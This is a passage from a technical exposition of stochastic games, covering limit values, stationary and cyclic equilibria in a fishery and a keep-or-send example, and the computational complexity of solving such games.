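be the amount that player 1 can guarantee with the counter at $k$. At $k = 9$ this is 0.45, and player 1 stops with probability 0.01. If player 2 chooses left, player 1 has a 0.01 chance of getting 1 for ever and otherwise continues with the counter at 8, which gives $0.01 + 0.99 \times g(8) = 0.45$. If player 2 chooses right, player 1 has a 0.01 chance of getting 0 for ever and otherwise continues with the counter at 10, which gives $0.99 \times g(10) = 0.45$. Neither choice lets player 2 reduce the guarantee.

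It is reasonable to count the unfinished game as worth about $\tfrac12$ because player 1 earns 1 for each right and 0 for each left, and left can never be ahead by more than 9. When it is ahead by exactly 9, the counter is at zero and player 1 stops for certain. Over $T$ rounds, a strategy that starts the counter at $k$ guarantees an average of at least

$$\frac{k}{2(k+1)} - \frac{k}{2T}.$$

A higher start brings the long-run guarantee closer to $\tfrac12$, but the benefit takes longer to appear. Starting at 99 instead of 9 raises the long-run guarantee from 0.45 to 0.495, but over 1,000 rounds the bound is 0.4455 for both starts.

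This counter has no upper limit. *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* explains that strategies using only the round number or only a finite memory are worthless to player 1, but a strategy that combines the round number with just two memory states can come arbitrarily close to $\tfrac12$. Seeing past play therefore matters in this game, although Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that it is irrelevant in discounted zero-sum games.

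### The limit of patient play

The Big Match has the same normalised value at every discount factor, but in general the value changes with $\gamma$. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games* (1976) that it always converges as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The value of the average payoff over $n$ rounds converges to the same limit as $n$ grows. Their proof describes the values and optimal stationary strategies for all discount factors with a single finite system of polynomial inequalities. A theorem of Tarski's about such systems then implies that near $\gamma = 1$ each value is a series in powers of $(1-\gamma)^{1/m}$ for some positive integer $m$.

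These fractional powers can make convergence slow. In the game with value $1/(1+\sqrt{1-\gamma})$, the limit is 1, but the value is only 0.909 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.990 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. In an MDP, the normalised values are ratios of polynomials in $\gamma$ when $\gamma$ is near 1, so their gap from the limit shrinks at least in proportion to $1-\gamma$.

Blackwell proved in 1962 that MDPs also have a stronger property, namely that some pure stationary strategy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a strategy is now called Blackwell optimal. Turn-based zero-sum games share this property. In the turn-based fishery, restraint in H and overfishing in D are optimal for every $\gamma$ above $\tfrac67$. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) derive general bounds on this threshold for turn-based games in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality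 in Stochastic Games*. Solving the game for a single discount factor above the threshold is enough to find Blackwell-optimal strategies. Player 1 has no Blackwell-optimal strategy in the Big Match because the optimal stopping probability is different for every $\gamma$.

Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that in every zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, the players have good strategies that don't require knowing the discount factor or the number of rounds. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, each player has one strategy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the limit value in all sufficiently long games and for all discount factors close enough to 1. Convergence of the values does not by itself imply that such strategies exist.

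In their strategy, player 1 keeps a working discount factor and plays a stationary strategy that is optimal in the discounted game with that factor. After payoffs that are high relative to the current value, player 1 raises the factor and becomes more patient. After low payoffs, player 1 lowers it, though never below its starting level. In the Big Match, this makes player 1 less likely to stop after player 2 has often chosen right and more likely to stop after player 2 has often chosen left, as in the counter strategy.

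Some games do not need this extra memory. According to Neyman, both players have optimal stationary strategies for the long-run average in turn-based games, games where one player controls the transitions, and irreducible games, where every pair of stationary strategies keeps the game moving among all the states.

Mertens and Neyman's guarantee also depends on how players measure the long run. Neyman considers criteria that give no weight to any finite set of rounds and do not change if all payoffs arrive one round later. Such a criterion can put all its weight on longer and longer blocks of rounds, spaced so far apart that they make up a vanishing share of all rounds. Neyman constructs one under which player 1 can guarantee only 0 in the Big Match, while player 2 cannot hold player 1 below $\tfrac12$, so the game has no value. In an MDP, a Blackwell-optimal stationary strategy is optimal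 under every criterion of this kind.

### A formula for the limit value

Mertens and Neyman's theorem did not include a practical formula for the limit. Attia and Oliu-Barton gave one in 2019, along with a new formula for the discounted value.

Attia and Oliu-Barton start from the ratio of determinants $d_s/d_0$ that gives the value of a stationary profile. Since $d_0$ is always positive, the ratio is at least $z$ exactly when $d_s - z\,d_0 \ge 0$. Unlike the ratio, this difference is linear in each player's mixed action in any one state. They therefore build a matrix $W(z)$ with entries $d_s - z\,d_0$, where the rows correspond to player 1's pure stationary strategies and the columns to player 2's. They prove that the game's value from $s$ is the only $z$ for which $\operatorname{val} W(z) = 0$.

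For the matching game with $\gamma = \tfrac12$, dividing out a common factor gives

$$W(z) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - z/2 & -z \\ -z & 1-z \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its value is positive at $z = 0.5$, negative at $z = 0.6$, and zero when $(1-z/2)(1-z) = z^2$, which is the equation $z^2 + 3z - 2 = 0$ again. The game's value therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Shapley's equations link the values of all the states, whereas this formula deals with one starting state at a time. However, it needs a larger matrix, with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rows if player 1 has two actions in each of ten states.

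For the limit, they use normalised totals, divide $\operatorname{val} W(z)$ by $(1-\gamma)^n$, where $n$ is the number of states, and let $\gamma$ approach 1. The limit value is the point at which the result changes from positive to negative as $z$ increases. The Big Match has three states, counting the two absorbing ones, and for $z$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{\operatorname{val} W(z)}{(1-\gamma)^3} = \frac{1-2z}{2-\gamma} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 - 2z.$$

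The sign changes at $z = \tfrac12$. The formula for the discounted value still holds when the action sets are compact and the payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions, but the formula for the limit does not. Vigeral found a game of this kind whose discounted values do not converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

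## General-sum games: stationary Nash equilibrium

Fink and Takahashi showed that every Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has at least one stationary Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, each state has one value, which both players can secure without coordinating. With general payoffs, a player's total discounted payoff can instead depend on which equilibrium the players are in.

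### A fixed point of best replies

Fink's proof follows Nash's proof for one-shot games, with stationary profiles in place of mixed ones. Take any stationary profile $\pi$. Each player $i$ then faces an MDP, and $W_i^\pi(s)$ is the most that player $i$ can achieve in it from state $s$. Choosing action $a_i$ in $s$ and playing optimally afterwards is worth

$$Q_i^\pi(s,a_i) = \bar r_i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar p_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\, W_i^\pi(s').$$

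Let $F(\pi)$ be the set of stationary profiles in which every player, in every state, gives positive probability only to actions that maximise $Q_i^\pi(s,\cdot)$. By the one-deviation test, these are exactly the profiles of stationary best replies to $\pi$. So if $\pi$ lies in $F(\pi)$, it is a stationary Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by switching to a strategy with memory.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a $\pi$ exists under three conditions.

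1. The set of stationary profiles is compact and convex. With finitely many players, states and actions, a profile is a finite list of probabilities. In the fishery there are four, one for each player and state, so the profiles form a four-dimensional cube. Without mixing there would be only its 16 corners, which do not form a convex set.
2. Every $F(\pi)$ is nonempty and convex. Some action attains the maximum because there are finitely many, and any mixture of maximising actions is just as good as each of them.
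3. $F$ has a closed graph. That is, if profiles $\pi^k$ converge to $\pi$, and best replies $\rho^k$ to them converge to $\rho$, then $\rho$ is a best reply to $\pi$.

The set of best replies is convex, as the second condition requires, even though, as shown earlier, a player's value is not linear in their own stationary strategy. In a one-shot game, convexity follows from linearity. Here it follows because a strategy is a best reply exactly when it uses only maximising actions in each state, and one can check each state separately.

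The third condition depends on discounting. Let $B_\pi$ be the Bellman operator of player $i$'s MDP when the others follow $\pi$. Fink showed that this operator is a contraction as long as $\pi$ stays fixed. For two profiles $\pi$ and $\pi'$, write $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the largest difference over all states. Then

$$\lVert W^{\pi'} - W^{\pi} \rVert \le \gamma\, \lVert W^{\pi'} - W^{\pi} \rVert + \lVert B_{\pi'} W^{\pi} - B_{\pi} W^{\pi} \rVert,$$

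and therefore

$$\lVert W^{\pi'} - W^{\pi} \rVert \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \lVert B_{\pi'} W^{\pi} - B_{\pi} W^{\pi} \rVert.$$

The averaged payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the others' strategies, so the right-hand side goes to zero as $\pi'$ approaches $\pi$. Optimal values are therefore continuous too. If $\rho$ used an action that was strictly worse than another against $\pi$, then for all large $k$ that action would also be strictly worse against $\pi^k$, yet $\rho^k$ would still use it. This is a contradiction, so the graph is closed and the theorem follows.

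Fink also noted that the argument still works if the players must choose from a smaller closed, convex set of strategies. For example, the fishery still has a stationary equilibrium if carelessness makes each crew overfish at least 5% of the time in each state. Each crew's strategy then only has to be a best reply among those the restriction allows.

Takahashi looked for the values and strategies together, using a map that takes a guess at both, updates the values by one round, and pairs them with the strategies that are optimal for that round. Hansen and Nie use a map of this kind for turn-based games and note that its fixed points correspond exactly to the stationary equilibria. Discounting (a stopping probability in Takahashi's version) keeps the values in a bounded range. In the fishery with $\gamma = 0.9$, if the guessed values are at most 40, the updated values are at most $4 + 0.9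 \times 40 = 40$.

A third proof, by Deng and colleagues, replaces the set of best replies with a single adjusted profile. Let $g_i(s,a)$ be the amount that player $i$ would gain, starting from $s$, by always playing $a$ in that state, or zero if there is no gain. The new probability of $a$ is

$$\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s) + g_i(s,a)}{1 + \sum_b g_i(s,b)}.$$

Suppose player 1 always overfishes and player 2 always restrains. Player 1 would gain 14.55 by always restraining in H, so the formula raises player 1's probability of restraint there from 0 to $14.55/15.55 \approx 0.94$. The map is continuous, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a profile that the map leaves unchanged. In that profile, no player can gain by changing strategy. The theorem does not imply that repeated adjustments lead to such a profile.

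### If an assumption fails

Infinitely repeated matching pennies is a Markov game with one state. It has no equilibrium in pure stationary strategies, so the existence theorem does not hold if players are restricted to pure strategies.

With discounting, a tiny change in strategy has only a small effect on payoffs. Suppose both fishery players overfish in D. If they restrain in H with probability 0.999 instead of 1, the value of a healthy stock falls only from 30 to 29.81 when $\gamma = 0.9$, but the long-run average falls from 3 to 1. The closed-graph argument therefore fails without discounting, and a stationary equilibrium may not exist. *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997) describes a three-player undiscounted game that has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one. All its equilibria rotate through several strategies. According to Neyman, it is still unknown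 whether every finite undiscounted game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, meaning one that the players can support in all sufficiently long games. Vieille proved in 2000 that every two-player game has one.

The assumption of finitely many states also matters. In a corrigendum to *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, Levy and McLennan (2014) give an example of a game that has no stationary equilibrium at any discount factor between 0 and 1. It replaces one of Levy's original examples, in which McLennan had found an error. The game has eight players, finitely many actions and payoffs that vary continuously with the state. The state is a number between 0 and 1 that never decreases. In each round the game either moves to a random higher number or jumps to 1, where all payoffs are zero. The payoffs of two players depend on a function of the state that is as jagged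 as the path of a randomly moving particle. In a stationary equilibrium, a certain sum of squares of expected future payoffs would have to increase with the state and yet equal zero at 1, which is impossible.

### Three equilibria in the fishery

The existence theorem does not determine how many equilibria there are. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three of the fishery's 16 pure stationary profiles are equilibria, and in each one both players use the same strategy.

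| What both players do | Value in H | Value in D | Equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain in both states | 30 | 24.55 | $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$ |
| Restrain in H, overfish in D | 30 | 10 | $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$ |
| Overfish in both states | 11 | 10 | always |

To derive the last column, let $\Delta = V(H) - V(D)$ be how much more a healthy stock is worth to a player than a depleted one. In H, overfishing for one season adds 1 to a player's payoff and lowers the probability of a healthy stock next season by one half, whatever the other player does. Restraint is therefore at least as good as overfishing exactly when

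$$\frac{\gamma \Delta}{2} \ge 1.$$

In D, restraint also lowers a player's immediate payoff by 1, but it raises the probability of a healthy stock by one half only if the other player shows restraint too.

If both players restrain in both states, subtracting the two value equations gives $\Delta = 3 + \gamma\Delta/2$, so $\Delta = 6/(2-\gamma)$. The condition becomes $3\gamma/(2-\gamma) \ge 1$, or $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$. This condition is the same in both states because each player's opponent restrains in both.

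If both restrain in H and overfish in D, then $\Delta = 2/(1-\gamma)$. Restraint in H requires $\gamma/(1-\gamma) \ge 1$, which is again $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$. Overfishing in D is always the best reply to overfishing there. The two thresholds coincide because at $\gamma = \tfrac12$ a depleted stock is worth 2 to each player whether they restrain or overfish in D, so each loses the same amount from a collapse.

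If both players overfish in every state, a healthy stock lasts only one season and $\Delta = 1$. Neither player gains by holding back in H, since $\gamma/2$ is always below 1, and neither can restore a depleted stock alone. This profile is therefore an equilibrium for every discount factor $\gamma$.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the game also has mixed equilibria. In one, both players always restrain in H and restrain in D with probability $\tfrac19$, which makes each of them indifferent between restraining and overfishing in D. In another, both always overfish in D and restrain in H with probability $11/27 \approx 0.41$, and the value of H is 12.22.

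Strategies from different equilibria of the fishery need not form an equilibrium together, unlike optimal strategies in a zero-sum game. Suppose the stock is depleted, player 1 restrains in both states, and player 2 restrains in H but overfishes in D. Each player's strategy comes from an equilibrium in the table, but player 1 gets 0 while player 2 gets 10, and player 1 would do better to overfish.

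### How depletion deters overfishing

In H, the payoffs for a single season are those of a prisoner's dilemma. If the stock stayed healthy whatever happened, the players would face the same game every season, and the only stationary equilibrium would be for both to overfish. A player who ignores the past cannot respond to the other's overfishing, so overfishing would add 1 to a player's payoff that season without reducing later payoffs.

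In the actual fishery, the state reflects some of the consequences of past actions. Suppose both players restrain in H and overfish in D, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A player who overfishes a healthy stock one time gains 1 but faces a one-half chance of a collapse that lowers their total by 20, an expected loss of $0.9 \times \tfrac12 \times 20 = 9$. Neither player has to remember who overfished, since both respond only to the depleted stock.

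The threat of a collapse would still deter overfishing even if a collapse were much less likely. If a lone overfisher caused one with probability $c$ instead of one half, the expected loss would be $18c$, and restraint would remain an equilibrium for any $c$ of at least $1/18$ (about 5.6%).

However, depletion is a crude deterrent, because it follows overfishing only half the time and then hurts the player who restrained as much as the one who overfished. If both players restrain in D as well, the stock recovers and the loss is smaller. The expected loss from overfishing once is then $0.45 \times 5.45 \approx 2.45$, which is still more than the gain of 1.

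### Why the contraction argument fails

For general payoffs, the natural version of value iteration replaces the value of each matrix game with the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Garrido-Merchán points out that this step is ambiguous, because a one-shot game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, and that a rule for selecting one does not make the step a contraction.

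In the fishery example, suppose the current guess at the values is $f(H)$ and $f(D)$ for both players, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If $f(H) - f(D)$ is just below $2/0.9 \approx 2.22$, overfishing in H is strictly better for each player whatever the other does, and the new value in H is $2 + 0.9 f(D)$. If the difference is just above 2.22, restraint is strictly better, and the new value is $3 + 0.9 f(H)$, which is about $5 + 0.9 f(D)$. A tiny change in the guess can therefore change the new value by about 3, so the update is not a contraction. No rule for selecting among equilibria can prevent this, because the one-shot game has only one equilibrium on each side of the threshold.

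The value jumps here because both players switch actions at once. A single decision maker switches only when the two actions are equally good, so the switch does not make the value jump. In the fishery, a player at the threshold is indifferent between their own actions but not between the other player's, so the other player's switch changes their value. The minimax theorem rules out jumps of this kind in zero-sum games.

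A contraction also has exactly one fixed point, but value iteration in the fishery can converge to two different ones if the rule is always to select the one-shot equilibrium with the highest total payoff. From a guess of zero, it converges to 11 and 10, the values of overfishing in every state. From a guess of 3 for H and 0 for D, it converges to 30 and 24.55, the values of restraining in every state.

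If the game had a known last round, players could avoid the problem by solving the one-shot games one round at a time, working backwards from the last. Jin and colleagues note that this does not work in the infinite-horizon game, which has no last round to start from. Value iteration still converges to an equilibrium from both starting guesses in the fishery, but some games have a stationary equilibrium that it never reaches.

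### The keep-or-send game

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) gives a turn-based example with two states. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The player choosing can keep, which leaves the game in the same state, or send, which moves it to the other state. The discount factor is $\tfrac34$, and the table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Keep | Send |
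|---|---|---|
| **State 1 (player 1 chooses)** | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **State 2 (player 2 chooses)** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets 1 per round by keeping. Player 1 would prefer the game to be in state 2 while player 2 keeps, and player 2 gets 3 whenever player 1 sends. None of the four pure stationary profiles is an equilibrium:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who gains by switching | Total without the switch | Total after switching once |
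|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | player 1, to send | 4 | $0.75 \times 12 = 9$ |
| send | keep | player 2, to send | 4 | $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$ |
| send | send | player 1, to keep | 0 | 1 |
| keep | send | player 2, to keep | 0 | 1 |

The totals in each row are for the player who switches, starting from the state that player controls. Each switch leads to the next row, and the last switch leads back to the first row.

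By Fink's theorem there must be a stationary equilibrium, so at least one player randomises. In fact both must, because each has a single best reply to either pure strategy of the other. Let player 1 send with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Player 1 must be indifferent in state 1. Keeping for ever is worth $1/(1-\tfrac34) = 4$, so sending must be worth 4 as well, which means that $\tfrac34 V_1(2) = 4$ and $V_1(2) = \tfrac{16}{3}$. Player 2's mixture has to produce this value:

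$$\tfrac{16}{3} = (1-q)\big(3 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac{16}{3}\big) + q\big(0 + \tfrac34 \times 4\big) = 7 - 4q,$$

so $q = \tfrac{5}{12}$. In the same way, player 2 must be indifferent in state 2, where keeping for ever is worth 4. Sending is worth 4 only if $V_2(1) = \tfrac{16}{3}$, and

$$\tfrac{16}{3} = (1-p)\big(0 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac{16}{3}\big) + p\big(3 + \tfrac34 \times 4\big) = 4 + 2p,$$

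which gives $p = \tfrac23$. These are the probabilities in the paper, and the derivation shows that no other stationary equilibrium exists.

The players in this turn-based game randomise because each one's best choice depends on what the other will do in later rounds, and no constant pair of choices is stable. In matching pennies, by contrast, players randomise to hide their next move from an opponent who moves at the same time, whereas here every action is visible before the next player moves. Zero-sum turn-based games never require randomisation. In general-sum turn-based games with three players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational.

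### Action values do not determine the mixture

An action value is what a player expects if the current joint action is $a$ and everyone follows the profile $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^\pi(s').$$

Q-learning and its multi-player variants store these action values and derive strategies from them. The values are enough in an MDP, because any action with the largest value is optimal. But in the equilibrium of the keep-or-send game, player 1's action values in state 1 are 4 for both keeping and sending. Player 1 is therefore indifferent, and these two values don't determine the probability of sending, which must be two thirds in the equilibrium.

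Player 2's action values don't determine player 1's mixture in state 1 either. They are 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends, which is compatible with any mixture of the two. The table compares the game with a slightly altered version that has the same equilibrium action values.

| | Original payoffs | Altered payoffs | Action values in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 | 4, 4 |
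| State 1, send | 0, 3 | 0.25, 3 | 4, 6 |
| State 2, keep | 3, 1 | 3.25, 1 | 7, 4 |
| State 2, send | 0, 0 | 0, 0.25 | 3, 4 |

In the altered game, the only stationary equilibrium is for both players to send with probability one half. A method that uses only the last column must return the same strategies for both games, so it is wrong in at least one of them. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that such a counterpart exists for every two-player turn-based game with two states, at most two actions in each, deterministic transitions and no pure stationary equilibrium.

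They noted that keeping the state values as well might solve the problem. In the original game, player 2's value in state 1 is $\tfrac{16}{3}$, two thirds of the way from 4 to 6, so player 1 must send with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}$. In the altered game the value is 5, which is halfway, so player 1 must send with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$. They knew of no algorithm that used both sets of values in this way.

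Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration, starting from zero, does not converge to the equilibrium values of the keep-or-send game under any rule for selecting one-shot equilibria. In a turn-based game, each one-shot game is a choice by one player, so every pass selects the action with the larger value for that player and produces a mixture only if there is an exact tie. The result also covers versions based on correlated equilibria, since these coincide with Nash equilibria when only one player has a choice.

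The convergence theorem for Nash-Q, Hu and Wellman's learning method, which uses Nash equilibria of the one-shot games, rules out such cases by assumption. Garrido-Merchán explains that the one-shot games that arise during learning must either all have a joint action that is best for everyone or all have a saddle point. In practice, this limits the result to games that are close to cooperative or zero-sum, and nobody can check the condition in advance.

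### Cyclic equilibria

If value iteration starts from a guess of zero on the keep-or-send game, the choices it computes repeat every five passes. Zinkevich and colleagues proposed treating such a cycle as the solution. A cyclic equilibrium is a finite list of stationary profiles that the players use in rotation, such that no player can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. If the list has only one profile, it is an ordinary stationary equilibrium.

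Later passes of value iteration correspond to having more rounds left, so the players use the profiles in reverse order. For the keep-or-send game, this gives the following plan:

| Round in the cycle | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | Player 1's value in state 1 | Player 2's value in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 2 | keep | keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |
| 3 | keep | send | 6.12 | 4.66 |
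| 4 | send | send | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 5 | send | keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |

Wherever play starts, it soon settles into a cycle. In round 4, the game is in state 1, player 1 sends, and player 2 receives 3. Player 2 then keeps for three rounds, which gives player 1 a total of 9, and sends the game back in round 3 of the next cycle. Player 2 is willing to send because player 1 will send in the next round, and player 1 is willing to send because player 2 will then keep for three rounds. In the state they control, both players always expect more than the 4 they would get there in the stationary equilibrium.

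The players need to know the state and their place in the cycle, but not what anyone did earlier. These are Markov strategies, and they become stationary if the state includes the position in the cycle. Unlike in tit-for-tat, where a player reacts to the other's last action, a player who deviates here faces the same schedule as before.

Cycles can be very long. Slides by Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), also titled *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, use a similar game in which each player can send or quit, and quitting ends the game. Player A gets 1 by quitting and 2 if player B quits. The cycle has four profiles when $\gamma = \tfrac23$, eight when $\gamma = 0.9$, and 693,149 when $\gamma = 0.999999$. In almost all of these profiles, both players send. Player A prefers to wait for B to quit as long as the discounted 2 exceeds 1, and at $\gamma = 0.999999$ a payoff takes about 693,147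 rounds to lose half its value.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration finds an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many passes for the class of two-state games above, if it selects one-shot equilibria with the highest total payoff. For general games, they gave an approximate test. If the values from two passes $k$ apart differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the $k$ profiles between them form a cycle in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma^k)$ by deviating. Since the values are bounded, two passes must eventually produce values this close, but it may take a long time and the cycle may be long.

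They also tested the method on random games with $\gamma = 0.75$. In turn-based games with two to five states, it converged 99.99% of the time to a cycle of at most 100 profiles. With simultaneous moves and three actions per player, it found a cyclic correlated equilibrium in about 99% of games. But in 26% of games with ten states, none of the eight versions of value iteration they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium. These results come from small games with random payoffs and deterministic transitions, so they are weak evidence about games with more structure. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) uses a different method to compute optimal correlated equilibria for infinite-horizon games with any number of players.

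### Identical payoffs and potential games

If all players have the same payoffs, a single planner's MDP over joint actions has a pure stationary optimal strategy. Each player can carry out their part of it, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, because a deviation that helped one player would raise the common total above its maximum. Value iteration also converges, since each pass takes a maximum over joint actions and is therefore a contraction.

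Equilibria worse than the best plan may remain even when players pool their payoffs. In the fishery game, pooling means that overfishing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, because overfishing in H lowers the other player's payoff by more than it raises the overfisher's. Restraining in H and overfishing in D is still an equilibrium, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth 10 to each player in D, compared with 24.55 under the best plan. Even players who know the best total can fail to reach it if several plans attain it. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents who score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 otherwise. If one pair learns to send 0 and another learns to send 1, an agent from the first pair will score 0 when matched with an agent from the second.

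A Markov potential game extends part of this to players whose payoffs differ. There must be a function $\Phi$ of the profile and the starting state such that, whenever one player changes strategy,

$$V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) = \Phi^{(\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i})}(s) - \Phi^{\pi}(s).$$

The players then act as if they were all maximising $\Phi$. For a given starting state, a pure stationary profile with the largest $\Phi$ is an equilibrium, because each player has a pure stationary best reply and no such reply can raise $\Phi$. If players take turns switching to better pure stationary strategies, $\Phi$ rises with each switch, so they never return to an earlier profile. Since there are finitely many such profiles, the process must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán describes potential games as the one general-sum class in which independent policy gradient,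 where each player improves their own strategy in small steps, is guaranteed to converge.

The keep-or-send game cannot be a potential game, because $\Phi$ would have to rise with each of the four switches and yet end at its starting value. Each state's one-shot game is trivially a potential game, however, because only one player has a choice in it. The potential condition must therefore hold for the discounted totals, not just for the payoffs in each state.

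The fishery fails the condition as well. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a healthy stock, suppose both players initially restrain in every state. Player 1 switches to overfishing in every state and loses 14.55. Player 2 then starts to overfish in D and gains 8.18. Player 1 returns to restraint and gains 14.55, and then player 2 does the same, with no change in payoff. This restores the original profile, but the changes add up to 8.18 instead of zero. The fishery still has pure equilibria, so a potential is sufficient for them but not necessary.

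If the weather alone determined the state of the stock, the fishery would be a potential game. Overfishing would add 1 to a player's own payoff in either state and have no effect on the future, so $\Phi$ could be the expected discounted number of times that players overfish. A potential makes an equilibrium easier to reach, but this $\Phi$ would be largest when both players overfish in every state, which is worse for both in H than restraint.

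Jin and colleagues proved that a turn-based game always has a pure stationary equilibrium if each player receives payoffs in only one state, which that player controls, and these payoffs all have the same sign. The proof applies an order-preserving transformation to each player's total payoff, which turns the game into a potential game. The keep-or-send game falls outside this class because each player is also paid in the state that the other controls.

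## How hard stationary solutions are to compute

Every finite discounted game has a stationary solution, but the fixed-point theorems used to prove this don't give an efficient way to find one. The difficulty depends on the number of players, whether their interests are opposed and whether they move at the same time.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. Here the input consists of the payoffs, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, written in digits. A discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999999$ has only six decimal places but makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ equal to a million. Value iteration needs about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ passes to bring the error in normalised values below $\varepsilon$. It is therefore fast for any fixed $\gamma$, but if $\gamma$ is part of the input, each 9 added to the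 end of a discount factor such as 0.999 multiplies the number of passes by ten.

The table gives the position at the end of November 2026, with "fast" meaning polynomial time.

| Game | Exact solution | Approximate solution |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | fast | fast |
| Turn-based, zero-sum | fast | fast |
| Simultaneous moves, zero-sum | as hard as comparing sums of square roots, or harder | slightly slower than polynomial |
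| General-sum | no fast method known, and the solution may be irrational | no fast method known for small errors |

### Markov decision processes

The optimal values of an MDP solve a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{s} v(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \;\text{ for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

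The constraints require each $v(s)$ to be at least as large as its Bellman update. Applying the update repeatedly to such a $v$ therefore never raises its value in any state. The updates converge to $V^*$, so every $v$ that meets the constraints is at least $V^*$ in every state. $V^*$ also meets the constraints, so it is the minimum.

Against a fishery player who always restrains, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the constraints are

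$$v(H) \ge 3 + 0.9\,v(H), \qquad v(H) \ge 4 + 0.45\,[v(H) + v(D)],$$

$$v(D) \ge 0.45\,[v(H) + v(D)], \qquad v(D) \ge 1 + 0.9\,v(D).$$

The smallest values that satisfy all four constraints are 30 and 24.55, as before. Only the two constraints for restraint hold with equality, so restraint is the best action in both states.

Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations it uses can grow with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. For an MDP, this means the number of states and the number of actions available in them.

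Two older methods, the simplex method for linear programs and policy iteration, already had this property for MDPs with a fixed discount factor. Policy iteration computes the values of a pure stationary strategy, switches to better actions and repeats. *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) cites the fixed-discount result and a proof that policy iteration can take exponentially many steps when the discount factor is not fixed.

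On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs, a result that Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. The discount factor enters the MDP's linear program only through the coefficients, so the algorithm's bound on the number of operations is the same for $\gamma = 0.999999$ as for $\gamma = 0.9$.

### Turn-based zero-sum games

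Shapley's equation for a turn-based game has a maximum in player 1's states and a minimum in player 2's. Replacing these with inequalities gives lower bounds on $v$ in player 1's states and upper bounds in player 2's. Lowering $v$ in one of player 2's states can allow lower values in many of player 1's states, so minimising or maximising a simple sum of the values no longer gives the solution.

Strategy iteration solves a series of MDPs instead. In the turn-based fishery with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose player 1 starts with the strategy of overfishing in H. Player 2's best reply is to overfish in D, and the values are −2.73 in H and −10 in D. Restraining once in H would improve player 1's total to $0.9 \times (-2.73) \approx -2.45$. Player 1 therefore switches to restraint, and the value in H rises to 0. Overfishing once would now be worth $3 - 4.5 = -1.5$, so player 1 cannot improve further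 and the strategies are optimal.

In principle, the method could pass through a large share of the pure strategies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of states. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that it is strongly polynomial if the discount factor is fixed. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, point out that this bound depends on $1/(1-\gamma)$ and so becomes very large for patient players. The version studied in *Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial*, which changes only one action at a time, is not strongly polynomial even when no transition is random.

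Discount factors very close to 1 matter because they connect discounted games with undiscounted ones. Andersson and Miltersen showed that turn-based discounted games with $\gamma$ in the input are as hard to solve as the same kind of game with long-run average payoffs. Both are also as hard as simple stochastic games, in which one player tries to reach a target state and the other tries to prevent it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of the three gives one for the others, and for decades nobody had one.

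On 5 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for turn-based games with long-run average payoffs that takes

$$2^{O((\log L)^2)}$$

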